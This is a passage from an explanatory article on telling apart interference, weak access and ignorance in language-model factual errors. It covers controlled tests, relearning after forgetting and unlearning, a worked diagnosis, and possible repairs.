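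Options that are easy to rule out cause the opposite problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 39% accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test with four options per question, when the model saw the options without the questions. If guessing from the options alone can reach 39%, a score of 70% implies that the model knows about 51% of the answers.

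Dodeen (2005), in *Using Distractors in Correcting for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, proposed a formula that accounts for how distracting each option is. The formula assumes that the most distracting option is the most nearly correct one. This may suit some school exams, but not a test for interference, where the most distracting option can be simply wrong. Open questions avoid most of these difficulties.

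### Counting the competitor's wins

Before reading the model's answers, the experimenter writes down the competing answer to each question, then counts how many of the wrong answers match. Open questions work better here too, because answer options can hide the pattern. When Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on preferences that changed during a conversation, its accuracy was nearly the same with and without answer options. But 82% of its wrong answers were old preferences when it answered freely, compared with 29% when it chose among options.

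A high count may only mean that the competitor is a popular guess. The model might often name Lagos, whether or not the message mentions it, because it is Nigeria's best-known city. The experimenter can check this by mentioning Kano instead and seeing whether the wrong answers change from Lagos to Kano. Guo and colleagues saw an effect of this kind in dialogues that repeated one old preference near the question, where that preference made up at least 94.5% of the old-value answers in both Qwen and Llama.

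Such a change shows that the mention influences the wrong answer, but not that the model has learned the right one. A model that never learned the capital may also repeat whichever Nigerian city was just mentioned.

### Removing the competitor

The third test replaces "Lagos" with a phrase that doesn't suggest an answer, such as "the region", and leaves the rest of the message alone. A control version keeps "Lagos" and removes a similar amount of irrelevant text, such as the remark about the 40 boxes. If interference causes the errors, replacing "Lagos" should correct more of them than removing the irrelevant text.

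The second version is necessary because irrelevant text can change a model's answers. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), adding unrelated Hindi text raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy on a multiple-choice test by about 12 points, to 77%. The researchers don't interpret this as a real improvement, because a small shift in the probabilities of the letters A to D can favour the right letter by accident. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell 10 points with a longer Chinese text.

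Testing only questions the model got wrong adds another bias, because a random change can correct some of those answers but can't make any of them more wrong. The experimenter should therefore make the same removals on questions the model got right and count how many answers become wrong.

Each question appears in both versions, so the comparison should be paired. McNemar's test, which that study also used, considers only the questions on which the two versions gave different results. If 60 errors are corrected only by removing Lagos and none only by removing the irrelevant text, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Counts of 25 and 20 would be very little evidence of a difference between the versions.

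Results for single questions are unreliable even when the average is clear. In Wang's redefined-word experiments, about a fifth of the cases went against the average. Using several neutral replacements for each question reduces the influence of any one replacement.

Removing the competitor deserves more weight than any other test because it weakens the suspected cause without adding information about the answer. For example, deleting "Lagos" from a message adds no evidence for "Abuja". The other tests are less conclusive because a cue reveals part of the answer and retraining can teach the model all of it.

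A correct answer after removing the mention of Lagos isn't enough on its own to show that the error was interference. A model that never learned the capital might guess Abuja because it knows the names of only a few Nigerian cities, though the isolated questions make this explanation less likely. The test can also miss interference, since the model still has the learned association between Lagos and Nigeria.

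### Varying the competitor's strength

If a competitor causes the errors, the errors should become more common as the competitor gets stronger. The message could mention Lagos once, three times or six times, with mentions of neutral places keeping its length the same. The following table applies the logistic formula for two answers to made-up scores.

| Competitor's score | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
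| Target's probability if the model holds it (score 6) | 95% | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Target's probability if it doesn't (score 0) | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The target's probability falls in both rows, and the margin falls by the same amount. A graded effect therefore shows that the competitor affects the scores, but not that the model knows the target. Tests with weak competitors are more useful, because the model should answer those correctly if it knows the target.

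The range of old values tested has to suit the model. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters handled more old values than smaller models did but still made errors with 64. The same models answered every question correctly in prompts of equal length without old values. An experiment that stopped at five or ten old values might have found no effect.

The rest of the prompt should stay the same as the competitor's strength varies. In Wang's experiments, average interference was 3.15 points when the prompt presented the new meaning as a rule in a game, but 1.75 points when the prompt described it as a technical convention. The effect of a change in wording could easily be mistaken for the effect of a change in the competitor's strength.

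### Giving a right cue and a wrong one

A model given the first letter of an answer may guess the rest from that cue. To account for this, the experimenter can use the crossed-cue control of Sok and colleagues, which involves starting the response once with "A" for "Abuja" and once with an equally plausible wrong letter, then comparing how confidently the model continues.

Sok and colleagues also used this confidence to choose between the two starts. In Llama-3.1 8B, this raised the share of questions answered correctly from 15% with no cue to 25%, compared with 30% when the model was always given the right start. So the model's confidence often identified the right start, even though the model hadn't produced it.

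The two starts have to be about equally plausible. When the wrong start was far more likely than the right one, the preference for the right one fell to about chance. A badly matched cue can therefore make stored knowledge look like ignorance. The cue also corrected fewer errors in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter and reveals less, than in English.

If the right cue helps while removing the competitor does nothing, weak access is a better explanation than interference.

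### Changing the network

Researchers who have the model's weights can look for components that support "Lagos" and switch them off, or replace their values with values from the version without Lagos. They should choose the components using one set of errors and test them on another. They should also switch off the same number of random components from the same layers, and check that the model still correctly answers the questions it got right before.

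Guo and colleagues made a comparison like this in Pythia-160M. They replaced selected inputs to the key of one attention head with values from a successful run, which restored 75% of the margin lost because of the old values. Replacing random inputs from the same layer restored 6%.

A change that removes errors does not always show what caused them. In another experiment, the researchers pushed the final internal values of Qwen and Llama towards the current value. This removed more errors than a random push of the same size, but they had used the correct answer to choose the direction. They point out that such a push can favour the right answer directly without showing what went wrong.

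A failed change is also weak evidence, because many components may support the competitor, or the target may need the same ones.

### Comparing relearning speed

A model that has kept part of a fact should need less training to relearn it than to learn a comparable new fact, much as Ebbinghaus relearned old lists faster than he had first learned them. The new fact has to match the old one closely, because a model that has already seen the names in a fact, or the form of the sentence, may learn it faster without having stored the fact itself.

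Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, controlled for this with invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". For each fact, one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the correct statement, a second saw both names but never in the same statement, and a third learned a wrong element. Zhou then trained every version on the same unrelated new facts for 100 updates before teaching it the correct statement.

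Over the first 16 updates, facts the model had once learned gained an average of 0.18 more log-odds than facts whose names it had only seen separately. Completely new facts took nearly four updates to reach a probability of 90% among the possible answers. Earlier learning reduced this by about 0.7 of an update, or 18%.

This is reasonable evidence that something about the fact itself had survived, but the saving is too small to diagnose a single fact. The model also hadn't completely forgotten the facts, which still had a lead of about 0.4 points when retraining began. The advantage in relearning remained after Zhou adjusted for this lead. The experiment covered only one small model.

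The versions that had learned a wrong element relearned no faster than those that had only seen the names, and possibly a little slower. So practice at answering the question doesn't explain the saving. But the result suggests that a competitor could slow relearning and hide a saving.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer case of slow relearning. A network learned rules at several levels, then trained on data with some of the rules deleted. Early in this second stage, it could relearn most of the deleted rules faster than an untrained network could learn them. After much longer training, it had lost this advantage at every level except the top. Rules at the bottom level took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, whatever point relearning started from, because the network first had to undo their suppression. Slow relearning is therefore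 poor evidence of ignorance.

#### Facts that seem lost after fine-tuning

Retraining is more convincing when it leaves out the facts to be tested. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

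The researchers retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this soon after the drop, and to 96% when they waited until the end of training on the new people. The retraining couldn't have taught the model the answers to the tested half, so the model must have kept them.

This rules out ignorance for most of those errors but leaves two explanations. The model may have lost the ability to retrieve the stored fact when asked the question, which would be weak access, or the new answers may have outweighed the old ones.

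Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found support for the second explanation in a similar setting. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies, then on new ones whose answers came from a different set of cities, employers and so on. The new training moved the internal values for all the old facts in roughly the same direction, which favoured the new set of answers. When they subtracted this common shift from the scores, the sudden drop in recall disappeared and only a slow decline remained.

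A test of the same idea in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts lost in the sudden drop, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

A shared bias towards a group of new answers was overriding all the old ones, without a separate competitor for each old fact. An experimenter who looked for one specific competitor per question could miss this kind of competition, even though the old facts would return quickly once the bias was gone.

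Continued training on the new facts was sometimes enough to restore recall of the old ones. OLMo recovered many old facts this way when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned answers, but not when they were about real products, whose names hinted at the manufacturer. Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift stayed useful for learning the product facts, so training never reversed it.

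O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) could look for specific competing associations in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* because they taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. The model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when each lesson repeated the same statement, compared with 46% when the lessons used varied examples of each fact.

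In 54 cases under the repetitive training, the model failed every question about a fact. In these cases, the original statement still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a later fact.

These results look a lot like retroactive interference, because a trace of the old fact remains and most of the wrong answers come from an identifiable source. But O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that weakening the later facts brought the old answers back, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown the old facts to be recoverable. A high probability for the statement could also reflect partial memory, such as remembering only that the sentence was about a metal.

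In a further experiment, retention seemed to depend more on how later facts were taught than on how the original fact was taught. After the model learned ten later facts by repetition, it answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact correctly, regardless of how it had learned that fact. When the ten later facts were taught with varied examples, it answered 44% to 48% correctly. This doesn't establish competition either, because repetition may just have changed the weights more.

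#### Facts that developers tried to remove

*Unlearning* is training that aims to remove selected material from a model, for example because it is private or dangerous. Researchers often use retraining to check whether the material is really gone.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied several unlearning methods to Yi-6B. One method lowered the model's accuracy on the material to be forgotten from 79% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single pass of retraining on the same material restored accuracy to about 77%.

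That recovery alone doesn't prove that the information survived, because the retraining data contained it. Retraining on unrelated text is a stricter test, and Xu and colleagues found that it also improved performance, though more slowly. They conclude that many methods suppress information without erasing it. After heavier unlearning, giving the model five examples in the prompt no longer restored its performance, but retraining still could, so a cue can fail even when retraining recovers a lot. Some unlearning was heavier still, and retraining could not repair the damage.

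*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similar sentence structure in the retraining text contributed more to recovery than a shared topic did, under all three unlearning methods it tested. Fast recovery may therefore mean that the model has regained a tendency to answer in a certain form, which would fit weak access better than a competing association for each fact. To control for this, the new facts used for comparison should be stated with the same sentence structure as the old ones.

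### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the model makes 200 errors on the capital questions but passes the isolated-fact test for 120 of them. Removing the competing city corrects 80 of those 120, while removing the same amount of irrelevant text corrects 20.

About 20 of the 80 corrections would probably have happened after any similar change to the message. That leaves about 60 errors, or 30% of the total, to attribute to competition from the city in the message.

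| Group | Errors | Possible explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed the isolated-fact test | 80 | Ignorance, weak access, or a competitor strong enough to win without being mentioned |
| Passed, and corrected by removing the competitor beyond the control rate | 60 | Competition from the city in the message |
| Passed, but any similar change would probably correct them | 20 | Near-ties, or a model that does better with shorter messages |
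| Passed, and not corrected by removing the competitor | 40 | Weak access in the longer question, another competitor, a misread question, or a lucky pass |

The 60 is an estimate of the number of such errors, and doesn't show which errors they are. Its precision depends on how much the two sets of corrections overlap. If removing the competitor also corrected all 20 errors that removing irrelevant text corrected, the 95% interval is about 49 to 71. If the two sets had no errors in common, it is about 44 to 76.

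The estimate may also be too low. Some errors that any change corrects could be interference in which the target and competitor were nearly tied. And Lagos may have caused some of the 80 failures on the isolated question.

The result also depends on how the experimenter tested knowledge. If the isolated-fact test was a single four-option question per fact, 120 passes out of 200 implies that the model knew only about 93 of the facts and guessed about 27 correctly. Asking several open questions about each fact would make lucky guesses much rarer.

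The experimenter could next try right and wrong cues on the 80 errors where the model failed the isolated-fact test and the 40 that removal didn't correct. If the model clearly preferred the right cues, many of these errors would probably not be due to ignorance. If it showed no preference, it may not have stored the facts, or the test may be too weak to detect them. Retraining might help distinguish these two possibilities, but only on average over many facts.

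The first four tests and the estimate of 60 require only the model's answers. Comparing confidence after two cues also requires token probabilities, which not every provider supplies. Without access to the weights, the experimenter can conclude that mentioning Lagos causes errors about facts the model knows, but can't determine which components are responsible or whether anything inhibits "Abuja".

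### Choosing a repair

When the city in the message causes the error, the simplest repair is to leave out details that the question doesn't need. An application could also send the question by itself first and then use the answer. When the competing association comes from training, developers could add examples that contrast the two answers, such as texts that describe Lagos as Nigeria's largest city and Abuja as its capital.

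Researchers with access to a model's internals may be able to weaken the competing association directly. Guo and colleagues redirected attention towards the current value without changing any weights. On direct questions about that value, this corrected most of the errors in which Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models gave an old value, and it kept nearly all the right answers.

If a repair works only on some errors, we need a way to find those errors without knowing the right answer. Hu and colleagues tested several ways to detect wrong answers to the scientist questions. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On questions where Llama-3.1-8B had learned both facts, methods based on uncertainty scored 0.52 to 0.59, while checking the answer against the profiles of both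 scientists scored 0.93.

If the model doesn't know a fact, it needs to get it from a search or from further training. The results of O'Neill and colleagues suggest that training on varied examples is better than repetition because it does less damage to what the model learned earlier. If the model knows the fact but has weak access to it, a more specific question or time to reason may be enough. Training on more wordings of the question could also help.

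If a model seems to lose knowledge after fine-tuning, developers should try a short refresher on some of the old material before teaching all of it again. They may also be able to prevent some of the loss by keeping the lowest layers of the network fixed while the model learns new material. When Zheng and colleagues did this, the model's final accuracy on the old questions rose from 11% to 44%.

When the cause doesn't matter, putting the right fact in the prompt is a good repair for all three kinds of error.
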